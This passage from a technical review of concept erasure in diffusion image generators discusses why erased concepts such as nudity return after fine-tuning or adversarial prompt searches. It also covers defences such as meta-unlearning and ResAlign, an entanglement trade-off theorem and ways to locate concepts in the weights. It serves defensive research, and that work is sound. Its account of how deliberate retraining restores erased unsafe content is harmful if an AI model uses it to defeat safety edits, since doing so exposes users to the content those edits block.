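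The theory is less conclusive than it looks, even for this simple denoiser. The measure $\gamma$ uses the worst case, so it drops to zero if just one fine-tuning direction is perpendicular to the forgotten subspace, and the bound then rules nothing out. A supporting calculation in the paper also gives a gradient of $2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ along every forgotten direction, whatever the fine-tuning pictures show, so overlap can't determine whether the weights change. A change in the weights also doesn't mean that the concept returns. If the fine-tuning pictures don't vary in some direction, the best linear denoiser treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it.

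Unlike the model in this theory, real networks respond to prompts and are not linear. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models. The theory also doesn't explain why EraseDiff and UCE gave such different results. Timing is another problem, because low curvature lets a weight move far but doesn't make it move quickly. In the horse example with $k = 0.05$ and a step size of 0.1, $u$ reaches 0.995 after 50 steps, while $v$ reaches only 0.22 and needs 500 steps to reach 0.92. Kim and colleagues saw the opposite order in Stable Diffusion, where erased content returned before the model had picked up the new style. Common training algorithms enlarge small gradients, which may account for some of the difference.

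### Edits that never settle

A different explanation is that erasure leaves the weights near the original model but not at a minimum of the ordinary training loss, so further ordinary training can move them back. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, point out that many erasing objectives have no stable end point. Gradient ascent is one example, and methods that substitute one prompt's prediction for another use a target that conflicts with ordinary denoising. The part of the objective that protects other concepts also keeps the weights close to their original values.

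Kim and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They erased a concept with one LoRA file and then trained a second on harmless pictures. When they subtracted the second file's weights from the original model, the model drew less of the erased concept. The harmless fine-tuning had apparently produced something like the reverse of the erasure, but they show this only through example pictures.

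For classifiers, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent success of unlearning to a mismatch between the last layer's features and the classifier applied to them. If the features survive, a small correction is enough to restore the old behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues propose giving the edited model a new solution to converge to. Their method, DiMUM, uses the ordinary denoising loss to train the model to produce replacement images for the erased prompt. They report that it resists later fine-tuning better than earlier methods. But this is again a substitution, so it doesn't necessarily remove the concept.

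### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to keep the erasure in a separate LoRA file, which Kim and colleagues remove during fine-tuning and reattach afterwards. The new training then has no erasure to undo. This requires the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers for customers. A user who downloads the model can leave the file off.

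Meta-unlearning, from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, assumes a hostile user. During erasure, the training program simulates a short retraining on the erased concept. It then adjusts the starting weights so that this retraining goes badly. For one simulated step of size $\tau$, the extra objective is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx -L_f+\tau\lVert g_f\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\; g_f\cdot g_r$$

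where $L_f$ is the error on pictures of the erased concept, $g_f$ is its gradient, $g_r$ is the gradient of the error on retained concepts, and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. Minimising the first term keeps the error on the erased concept high. The second term shrinks the gradient, so that relearning is slower. The third pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that relearning the concept damages related ones. Suppose a developer has erased golf balls, $g_f$ is (1, 0), and the gradient for other white spheres is (−0.5, 0.8). A retraining step of size 0.1 lowers the error on golf balls by about 0.1 and raises the error on white spheres by about 0.05.

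Gao and colleagues combined this objective with six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on nudity. After the longest deliberate retraining on one of their datasets, a detector flagged 22.5 to 59.9 percent of pictures from the ordinary erased models, depending on the method, and 15.5 to 43.0 percent from those with meta-unlearning. After harmless fine-tuning, it flagged 6.3 to 26.8 percent without meta-unlearning and 2.8 to 7.8 percent with it. Picture quality before fine-tuning stayed about the same. The defence doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, but it only slows the concept's return under deliberate retraining. The intended damage was also partly temporary. A related everyday concept vanished after the first retraining step and then gradually improved, though its quality stayed low.

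ResAlign extends the idea to harmless fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, add a penalty for whatever simulated fine-tuning brings back:

$$\min_\theta\ L_h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\,\big[L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_h(\theta)\big]$$

$L_h$ is the negative of the denoising error on unwanted pictures, so a lower value means stronger erasure. $R$ penalises changes to other concepts, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the weights after fine-tuning. If the error on unwanted pictures falls from 0.9 to 0.4 during the simulation, the penalty is $0.5\beta$. The program repeats the simulation with varied datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings, so that the protection doesn't depend on a single scenario.

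Calculating how the starting weights affect the result of a long fine-tuning run would normally take too much memory. ResAlign therefore treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a simpler problem:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\ L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\gamma$ now controls how far the weights may move. This requires only the final weights and not the whole path that led to them.

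Li and colleagues report that ResAlign stayed safe better than earlier methods across many kinds of fine-tuning, including when the data contained some harmful pictures or the tester adapted to the defence. Because the protection is in the weights, it works without the user's cooperation. But the approximation assumes fine-tuning stays close to the starting point, and a determined user can train for longer.

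Aladawi and colleagues' defence, projected gradient unlearning, is much cheaper than meta-unlearning, at about 6 minutes compared with 2 hours. The developer first chooses concepts that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these include pearls, marbles and eggs. The program records the inputs to each of the denoiser's layers as it draws them and finds the main directions in those inputs. It then trains the erased model a little further, removing the part of each gradient that lies along those directions:

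$$\nabla L\ \leftarrow\ \nabla L-\nabla L\,P$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the protected directions. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4).

On models erased with ESD-u, projected gradient unlearning stopped Van Gogh's style from reviving, which it had previously done at checkpoint 6, and delayed the revival of golf balls from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4. Meta-unlearning stopped golf balls from reviving but only delayed the revival of Van Gogh's style to checkpoint 7. The two methods differed less on Van Gogh's style than this suggests, because the classifier's highest rates were 28.6 percent with projected gradient unlearning and 35.2 percent with meta-unlearning, on either side of the 30 percent threshold for counting a concept as revived. For golf balls, the highest rates were 40.0 and 22.5 percent, respectively.

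The paper says that its projection guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the golf ball results contradict this. The projection applies only to the developer's own extra training. It keeps each layer's output the same for inputs in the protected directions, but it does not limit the gradients that someone else uses later. The developer releases ordinary weights, which users can fine-tune in the usual way without the projection. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra erasing steps, since the comparison model didn't receive any. The choice of protected concepts seems to matter, because golf balls returned at checkpoint 2 when Aladawi and colleagues protected other sports balls instead of objects that looked similar.

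## Why thorough erasure damages related concepts

An edit that withstands both unusual inputs and later fine-tuning probably has to change a model more thoroughly than UCE or ESD does. The third premise of the fragility argument is that such an edit also damages concepts the developer wants to keep. The earlier probes of Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggested this, since gradient ascent and STEREO resisted the searches well but did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to entanglement, meaning that the internal activity that produces one concept overlaps with the activity that produces others.

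### How much concepts overlap

Wang and colleagues record the activity at one cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser, halfway through the 50 denoising steps. They average the layer's output over all positions in the picture, which gives one vector, $\Phi_\theta(p)$, for each prompt $p$. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show the concept. Separate points have no volume, so the definition widens each region to include everything within a distance $\rho$ of a point. If $R_u$ is the widened region of the target concept $u$, and $R_c$ that of another concept $c$, the entanglement coefficient is

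$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

It is 0 if the target shares none of its region with other concepts and 1 if it shares all of it.

Nobody can calculate such volumes in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They ran 50 prompts containing "horse", then reran them with the word replaced by each of ten possible neighbours and three unrelated concepts. Seven candidates had average vectors close enough to count as neighbours: pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule. They estimate $\kappa$ as the share of horse vectors that have a neighbour's vector within $\rho$, the median distance between two horse vectors.

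This share was 0.81 for horse, 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear and 0.77 for cat, but only 0.27 for castle. Castle also has six neighbours, such as palace and fortress, but each covers only 5 to 12 percent of the castle vectors, while mares alone cover 78 percent of the horse vectors.

The ranking of the five concepts by $\kappa$ is fairly stable, but the values vary. Castle's estimate ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers, and at denoising step 10 it is 0.77, almost as high as horse's. $\kappa$ is therefore more useful for comparing concepts than as a precise share.

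### The trade-off theorem

The theorem relates $\kappa$ to two properties of an edit. The first is $\varepsilon$ from the every-prompt standard, the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept. The second is $\gamma$, a limit on how far the edit moves the vectors of prompts about other concepts, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert\Phi_{\theta'}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\rVert<\gamma$$

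Here $\theta$ denotes the original weights and $\theta'$ the edited ones, and the average gives every other concept equal weight. Wang and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The constant $L$ measures smoothness. If a vector moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most $L \times d$. The proof has four steps, here for a developer who erases horses:

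1. Take a prompt that made the original model draw a horse. After the edit, the probability of a horse is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By the smoothness assumption, a fall of this size means that the prompt's vector has moved by at least $\Delta=(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region overlaps with other concepts. Assume that at least the same share of prompts about other concepts land in this overlap, and that the edit moves their vectors by at least $\Delta$ too.
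4. Even if all the other vectors stay where they are, the average movement is at least $\kappa\Delta$, which equals $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

It follows that if $\kappa$ is above zero, no edit can erase a concept perfectly and leave the activity for all others unchanged.

With perfect erasure ($\varepsilon=0$) and $L=0.0034$, the minimum movement is 0.81/0.0034, or about 238, for horse and 0.27/0.0034, or about 79, for castle. After erasing each concept with STEREO, Wang and colleagues measured average movements of 233.4 for horse's neighbours and 75.9 for castle's. This close match doesn't independently test the formula, because they obtained $L$ by fitting the formula to these same measurements.

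The fit does test whether one value of $L$ suits all five concepts. The values range only from 0.0032 to 0.0035, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the theorem. But they estimated $\kappa$ at the middle layer and measured the movements at a later one. They also report $\kappa$ for the later layer: 0.61 for horse, 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those values, the same calculation gives an $L$ of 0.0015 for cat and 0.0050 for castle, so a single constant no longer fits.

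### Testing the assumptions

Wang and colleagues checked smoothness by comparing hundreds of pairs of prompts on the unedited model. The probability of a concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. (This isn't comparable with 0.0034, which comes from another layer and from vectors that they did not average.) But the proof compares an original model with an edited one, and an edit might change the picture without changing activity at the chosen layer. SEOT, which alters a prompt's text vectors at generation time, seems to do this. Wang and colleagues could not measure its effect at the later layer, yet after SEOT erased castles, 98 percent of pictures from prompts that named a castle no longer counted as castles. To allow for this at that layer, $L$ would have to be so large that the theorem's minimum would be close to zero.

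The proof also requires every successful erasure to move every vector in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. Six methods that erased the concept of horses moved the horse vectors by roughly 6 to 16 units on average. These averages don't establish a minimum for each prompt, let alone for future methods.

Applying the same minimum to donkeys is harder to justify. A donkey prompt's vector may be close to a horse prompt's, but the prompt produces a donkey, so robust erasure doesn't directly require the edit to move that vector. Wang and colleagues argue from continuity that nearby vectors should move by similar amounts. But their averaged vector omits the prompt and most of what the denoiser computes, and an edit could use that information to treat the two animals differently.

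The weakest assumption is that the share of affected prompts is at least as large as the share of overlapping volume. Wang and colleagues classify pictures with a list of 65 concepts. Horse has seven neighbours among the other 64, and they report that concepts outside this neighbourhood add almost nothing to the overlap. Even if every prompt about the seven neighbours fell in the overlap, that would be 11 percent of prompts about other concepts, while the proof requires 81 percent.

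The argument is much more plausible for close neighbours than for all other concepts, as the measurements for STEREO illustrate. After STEREO erased horses, 7.5 percent of pictures from indirect horse prompts still showed a horse. With this as $\varepsilon$ and $L=0.174$, the theorem's minimum average movement is 4.3. STEREO moved the vectors of related animals by about 9.0 on average, but those of castles and cars by only 2.1. If horse's seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and the other 57 concepts by 2.1, the average would be about 2.9, below the minimum. The true $\varepsilon$ could be higher than 7.5 percent, since it depends on the worst prompt, and a higher value would lower the minimum.

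Finally, the theorem describes movement inside the model, not picture quality. Smoothness means a small movement can have only a small effect, but a large movement doesn't have to do harm. When ESD erased castles, it moved their neighbours' vectors by 128.4 and preserved 83 percent of the model's ability to draw them. STEREO moved them by only 75.9 and preserved 32 percent. When the two methods erased dogs, they moved the neighbours by similar distances (235.4 for ESD and 257.0 for STEREO), but ESD preserved 93.5 percent and STEREO 1.8 percent.

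Other theoretical work doesn't close these gaps. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also claim that erasing a more entangled concept must reduce quality more, but they only sketch the proof and leave its constants unspecified. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive when a concept is perfectly erased from a representation, but its method assumes that the representation takes only finitely many values. Entanglement is a good reason to expect collateral damage, but nobody has proved that every thorough edit of an image generator must cause it.

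### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues also compared thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same five concepts. Besides methods described earlier, the comparison includes CPE, which trains small add-on gates; TRUST, which fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target concept; and SAeUron, which switches off selected internal features while the model runs.

For the table's "target erased" column, a classifier labelled pictures generated from prompts that name the target. The column gives the percentage it did not label as the target. The other two columns compare how often the classifier recognises other concepts before and after the edit, where 100 means no loss.

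| Method | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
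| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| SAeUron (without castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |

No method averages both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preserving neighbours. These thresholds are round numbers, not predictions of the theorem, and TRUST would pass if the second were 75. Erasure always damages neighbours more than unrelated concepts, which fits the entanglement account. But methods that erase equally well can do very different amounts of damage. CPE and STEREO both erase the target concepts almost completely, yet CPE preserves 71.9 percent of the ability to draw neighbours and STEREO preserves 18.0 percent. Since both methods erase the same concepts, much of STEREO's damage must come from the method.

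A few methods passed both thresholds on single concepts. On castle, SEOT scored 98.0 and 98.2, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. Wang and colleagues also tested four of the methods on five extra concepts, including snake, on which ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3. Castle and snake have the lowest $\kappa$ of the ten concepts, at 0.27 and 0.37. In the published results for individual concepts, no method passed both thresholds on a concept with a $\kappa$ of 0.52 or more.

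Damage also tends to rise with $\kappa$. After STEREO's edits, preservation of neighbours fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, from 32.0 percent for castle to 1.8 percent for dog. For the five extra concepts, the average over four methods fell only from 65.0 percent for snake to 58.8 percent for car, whose $\kappa$ is 0.83. This smaller drop may understate the effect, because the same methods erased cars less thoroughly. ESD, for example, scored 97.9 on erasing snakes but 60.5 on erasing cars.

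A bigger problem is that some of the neighbours are kinds of the target. Dog's neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and car's include sedan, coupe and hatchback. A developer who erases dogs presumably wants labradors gone too. Yet the comparison counts the dog as erased if the edited model responds to "dog" with a picture that the classifier labels "labrador", and it counts a labrador drawn on request as a preserved neighbour. STEREO's score of 1.8 for dog may therefore be largely a sign of success. High overlap is also unsurprising when the neighbours are kinds of the target.

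Cat is a fairer case because four of its five neighbours are lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. STEREO still preserved only 27.6 percent, while AdvUnlearn erased cats completely and preserved 72.4 percent.

### Tests with clearer neighbours

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this confusion by scoring synonyms and lookalikes separately. If a developer erases "cat", a good edit should also remove "kitten" and keep "tiger". Across ten such cases, the unedited model drew the lookalikes recognisably 85.0 percent of the time. After AdvUnlearn's edits, this fell to 64.3 percent, and the model still drew the target 8.7 percent of the time when it was requested. After UCE's edits, the model drew the lookalikes 82.7 percent of the time, but it also drew the target 41.8 percent of the time.

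The damage was greater for artistic styles. When AdvUnlearn erased an artist, recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0 to 27.4 percent. UCE kept it at 61.0 percent, but its models still imitated the erased artist 21.1 percent of the time. These results show the same trade-off as the thirteen-method comparison, but they don't depend on treating labradors as a concept that should be preserved.

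An edit can damage related concepts even when it fails to erase every kind of the target, so the damage is not only a result of complete erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on everyday objects and found that concepts closer to the erased one were damaged more. After an edit to erase a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car", still produced the category in more than 80 percent of cases across six categories.

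None of this establishes that overlap causes the damage. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) point out in *I-CARE* that unbalanced fine-tuning data or badly chosen settings could also harm related concepts. They recommend adjusting methods until they erase equally well before comparing the damage. The thirteen-method comparison mostly uses each method's published settings, so it is a better guide to how the methods perform as people use them than to the best balance each could reach between erasing a concept and preserving related ones.

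### What removing nudity does to other pictures

Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so their results don't establish how the trade-off works for harmful concepts. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, provide some relevant evidence. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a wide range of methods, then tested the edited models on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". One benchmark measures eight skills, including matching colours to the right objects, putting objects in the right places and producing the right number of them.

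The table gives results for some of the methods. The last column shows how much worse the models followed neutral versions of the nudity prompts, such as "a man" instead of "a naked man".

| Method | Nudity prompts blocked | Average of eight skills | Change on neutral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 0.321 | – |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | −1.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | −14.7% |
| ResAlign (version favouring quality) | 100% | 0.312 | −11.4% |
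| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | −9.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | −64.5% |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | −74.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | −92.7% |

Across all the methods, scores fell by an average of 41.4 percent for placing objects side by side or above one another, 29.4 percent for colours, 26.0 percent for textures, 22.9 percent for counting and 9.9 percent for shapes. On a second benchmark, run on fewer methods, scores fell by an average of 19.5 percent for drawing a single object and 36.8 percent for drawing two objects together. Some edited models could still draw each object on its own but often left one out when a prompt asked for both. AdvUnlearn's model, for instance, scored 0.931 on single objects, slightly above the unedited model, but 0.199 on pairs, down from 0.351.

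Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and preserving these skills, but their results include clear exceptions. ACE and ResAlign blocked nearly all the nudity prompts and kept the average skill score almost unchanged. ACE's score for placing objects fell by 31.2 percent, which gains elsewhere offset in the average, but the unedited model was already poor at this, scoring only 0.117. The erasure scores also come from a fixed list of 200 prompts, so they don't show whether either method would withstand a determined search for ways around it.

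Both exceptions damaged concepts related to the erased one more than unrelated concepts, as the entanglement account predicts. The losses on bananas and dogs are harder to explain by entanglement, because those subjects have little to do with nudity. EraseDiff and SalUn seem to have damaged the model in general.

People are the concept most obviously related to nudity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, generated pictures from prompts that asked for a person, then had a scoring model choose the best match for each from "person" and 80 unrelated object names. It chose "person" for 97% of the unedited model's pictures, 36% after AdvUnlearn had removed nudity and 11% after STEREO had. STEREO's model still drew figures, but they were barely recognisable. These percentages depend heavily on the scoring model. A different one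 chose "person" for 80% of AdvUnlearn's pictures and only 47% of the unedited model's.

Some of this harm may come from how a method learns what to erase. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes SalUn's poor results to training on unsafe images, which led the model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such damage with ReCARE, which collects harmless words that often accompany the erased concept and trains the model to keep its response to them. ReCARE scored 0.94 on people, and a vector search recovered nudity in 11.1 percent of pictures from its model, compared with 19.6 percent for STEREO. ReCARE did better than STEREO on both measures, so STEREO's level of robustness can be achieved with less damage. But ReCARE's erasure was still far from perfect.

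### Newer models

Nearly all this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on Stable Diffusion XL, with one method, ESD, and three concepts. As predicted, preservation of neighbours fell as $\kappa$ rose, from 90.9 percent for cat ($\kappa$ = 0.65) to 85.0 percent for castle ($\kappa$ = 0.72) and 77.1 percent for dog ($\kappa$ = 0.92).

Damage to neighbours was much worse on Flux, where ESD preserved only 35.6 to 40.5 percent for the same three concepts but more than 95 percent for unrelated ones. Erasure was still incomplete, at 78 to 85 percent. These results don't test the theorem, because Flux has no separate cross-attention layers and the substitute measure of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots. Wang and colleagues also used different ESD settings on each model, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage is due to Flux itself.

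Castle's $\kappa$ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in Stable Diffusion XL. Overlap therefore depends on the trained model as well as the concept, so some researchers try to reduce it during training.

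## Where an image generator stores a concept

A developer who knew exactly which weights hold the information for drawing donkeys might be able to delete them without affecting how the model draws horses. Some researchers argue that erasure cannot last without this knowledge. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that every erasure method depends on identifying what to erase inside the model. If this is identified inaccurately, they argue, traces of the concept stay recoverable and erasure damages other concepts.

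Erasing a concept does not always require knowing where the model stores it. Gradient ascent and task vectors don't need that information, and they resisted the probes of Stable Diffusion 1.4 better than most methods. But both damaged other concepts, so knowing where a concept is stored may still be necessary for removing it without damaging others.

### Detection, control and storage

"Where is the donkey?" can be a question about detection (where the network's activity shows that the picture contains a donkey), control (where an intervention determines whether one appears), or storage (which weights hold the information needed to draw one). These three questions can have different answers, even in a tiny network.

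Suppose a switch $s$ is 1 when the prompt contains "donkey", and a hint $h$ is 1 when the unfinished picture already has a rough donkey outline. The network has two copies of its donkey-drawing circuit, with strengths $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. The donkey in the finished picture has strength

$$y=\max(a,b)\times\max(s,h)$$

A monitor $m$ also copies the value of $y$, but nothing else in the network uses it.

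| Change to the network | Prompt says "donkey" | Picture starts from an outline |
|---|---|---|
| None | Donkey | Donkey |
| Set the monitor $m$ to 0 | Donkey | Donkey |
| Set the switch $s$ to 0 | No donkey | Donkey |
| Delete one copy ($a=0$) | Donkey | Donkey |
| Delete both copies ($a=b=0$) | No donkey | No donkey |

The monitor detects donkeys perfectly, but changing it does not affect the generated images. The switch controls whether the word "donkey" has an effect, but it contains no information about a donkey's ears or coat. The two copies both contain that information, but a researcher who deleted one part at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, because the generator could still draw donkeys using the other.

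### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way of finding which layers carry a concept. Researchers first used it on language models, and in 2023 Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion. It has four steps:

1. Run the model normally on a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and record the activity of every layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh", so that the style disappears.
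3. Repeat the noisy run, but at every denoising step replace one layer's activity with the recording from the normal run.
4. Measure how much of the style returns, then do the same for the next layer.

Suppose the picture's match to the prompt scores 0.30 in the normal run, 0.18 in the noisy run, and 0.27 when one layer's normal activity is restored in the noisy run. That layer's effect is 0.27 − 0.18 = 0.09, out of the 0.12 lost to the noise.

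Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions through the 70 layers of the U-Net and found that each depended on several layers, though not the same ones. The first self-attention layer mattered only for style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. In the text encoder, all four depended on a single place, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the concept's name. Basu and colleagues' method for erasing a style in under a second edits this layer.

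A large effect from copying a layer's activity shows that information passes through the layer, but not that its weights hold that information, because the copied activity includes the results of all earlier computation. In the toy network, restoring the activity of either drawing circuit or of the switch brings back the donkey. The text-encoder result looks much more like a switch than a store, since the encoder only processes words and the denoiser has to produce the brushstrokes.

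The single text-encoder location is also specific to some models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. They suggest that it arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder alone, since Stable Diffusion XL combines two text encoders and DeepFloyd uses one of a different type. When they traced the U-Nets, they found no common pattern there either. About 5 percent of layers mattered in Stable Diffusion XL, and none mattered strongly in DeepFloyd.

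LocoGen was therefore developed in 2024 as a more direct test. It gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, but gives a few neighbouring ones a version without the artist's name. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. Two layers were enough for styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough in Stable Diffusion XL. Objects needed two layers in the first model and five in the second, in different places from the styles. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the individual prompt. Different layers controlled who appeared as the British monarch and who appeared as the US president.

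The 2023 tracing had suggested that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant, but the two results are compatible because a layer can be necessary for a style without being sufficient to produce it. Tracing tests whether one layer can restore a style by itself, while LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers no longer receive the artist's name. LocoGen changes only the text that enters the layers, not their weights, so it tests which layers control the style but doesn't show where the style is stored.

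### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended this work to three newer models: PixArt-α, Flux and SANA. Their method measures how much each word adds to the picture in each of the model's blocks. For word $j$ and picture position $i$, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert \sum_{h}\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert$$

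The sum runs over a block's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. For each head $h$, $\text{attn}$ is the weight the position gives the word, $v$ is the word's value vector and $W_o$ converts the result into the form the next layer uses. A word can get a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Zarei and colleagues average the contributions over positions, prompts and random starts, then rank the blocks. To check the ranking, they give the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman", and see whether Batman disappears from the image.

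The tests covered artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. SANA, which has only ten blocks, concentrated most concepts in a few of them. PixArt-α spread them more widely over its 28 blocks, with Picasso's style depending on six to eight and Van Gogh's on about twelve. In Flux, which has 57 blocks, withholding a concept's name from the top blocks suppressed characters, places and celebrities much more than animals.

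The ranking is a good shortcut for finding the blocks that control a concept, but it doesn't always pick the best set. When Zarei and colleagues withheld artists' names from the six top-ranked blocks of PixArt-α, the average style score fell from 0.848 to 0.778. Trying every run of six neighbouring blocks took about 28 times as long and found a run that lowered the score to 0.767.

For each of 30 artists, fine-tuning only five of PixArt-α's blocks, chosen using the ranking, erased the artist's style about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It also did less damage to other styles and used roughly 30 percent less memory. But the training objective makes the artist's name behave like a broader phrase such as "a painting". This is a substitution like UCE's, so it does not necessarily remove the style from the model.

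### Deleting individual weights

A block contains millions of weights, most of which have nothing to do with Van Gogh. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked for the few that do. They searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process each picture position separately, and scored every weight $W_{ij}$ by its size times the strength of the activity that reaches it:

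$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\times\lVert H_j\rVert$$

ConceptPrune scores a weight by multiplying its magnitude by the strength of its input. It sets the weight to zero if its score on prompts for the erased concept is among the highest in its row and exceeds its score on similar prompts without the concept. For example, if a weight is −0.5 and its input has a strength of 4 on the first set of prompts and 1 on the second, its scores are 2.0 and 0.5, so ConceptPrune deletes it if 2.0 is among the highest scores in its row. The method deletes about 0.12 percent of the model's weights and requires no training.

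Across ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8 percent of pictures on average and other objects in 80.4 percent. The method was also fairly resistant to a program that searched for prompts that would bring the concept back. The search succeeded on 2 percent of attempts for Van Gogh's style, 22.2 percent for churches and 34 percent for parachutes, and never for garbage trucks. Against UCE, it succeeded on 94 percent of attempts for Van Gogh's style and 38 percent for garbage trucks.

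ConceptPrune has done less well in later tests. In Chavhan and colleagues' first test, a classifier recognised each of the ten erased objects, including churches, in at most 6.9 percent of pictures. But *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ConceptPrune erased churches in only 28 percent of pictures when run on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two teams used different prompts and classifiers, which may explain some of the gap.

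Chavhan and colleagues also found that erasing the English springer removed a few related breeds. A likely reason is that single neurons often serve several concepts, so a weight that helps draw a springer's ears may also help draw another spaniel's.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It converts a layer's activity $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, called features, keeps only the few largest, and then tries to reconstruct the original activity:

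$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Training lowers the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as butterflies or a brick-like texture.

Cywiński and Deja (2025) used such features for erasure in *SAeUron*. They trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, on activity from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. They then scored each feature for each concept by taking the feature's share of total activity on prompts with the concept and subtracting its share on prompts without it. For example, a feature that accounts for 6 percent of activity on donkey prompts and 0.5 percent on others scores 0.055. A feature for grass might have shares of 5 and 4 percent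 and score only 0.01.

While the model draws, SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number and converts the result back into ordinary activity. The full rule for a selected feature $f_i$ is

$$f_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_i\,f_i\quad\text{if } f_i \text{ is above its usual average}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average on pictures of the concept and $\gamma$ is negative. With $\gamma=-1$ and $\mu_i=2$, a donkey feature at 3 becomes −6. SAeUron therefore pushes the activity hard in the opposite direction, where simply switching the feature off would set it to 0.

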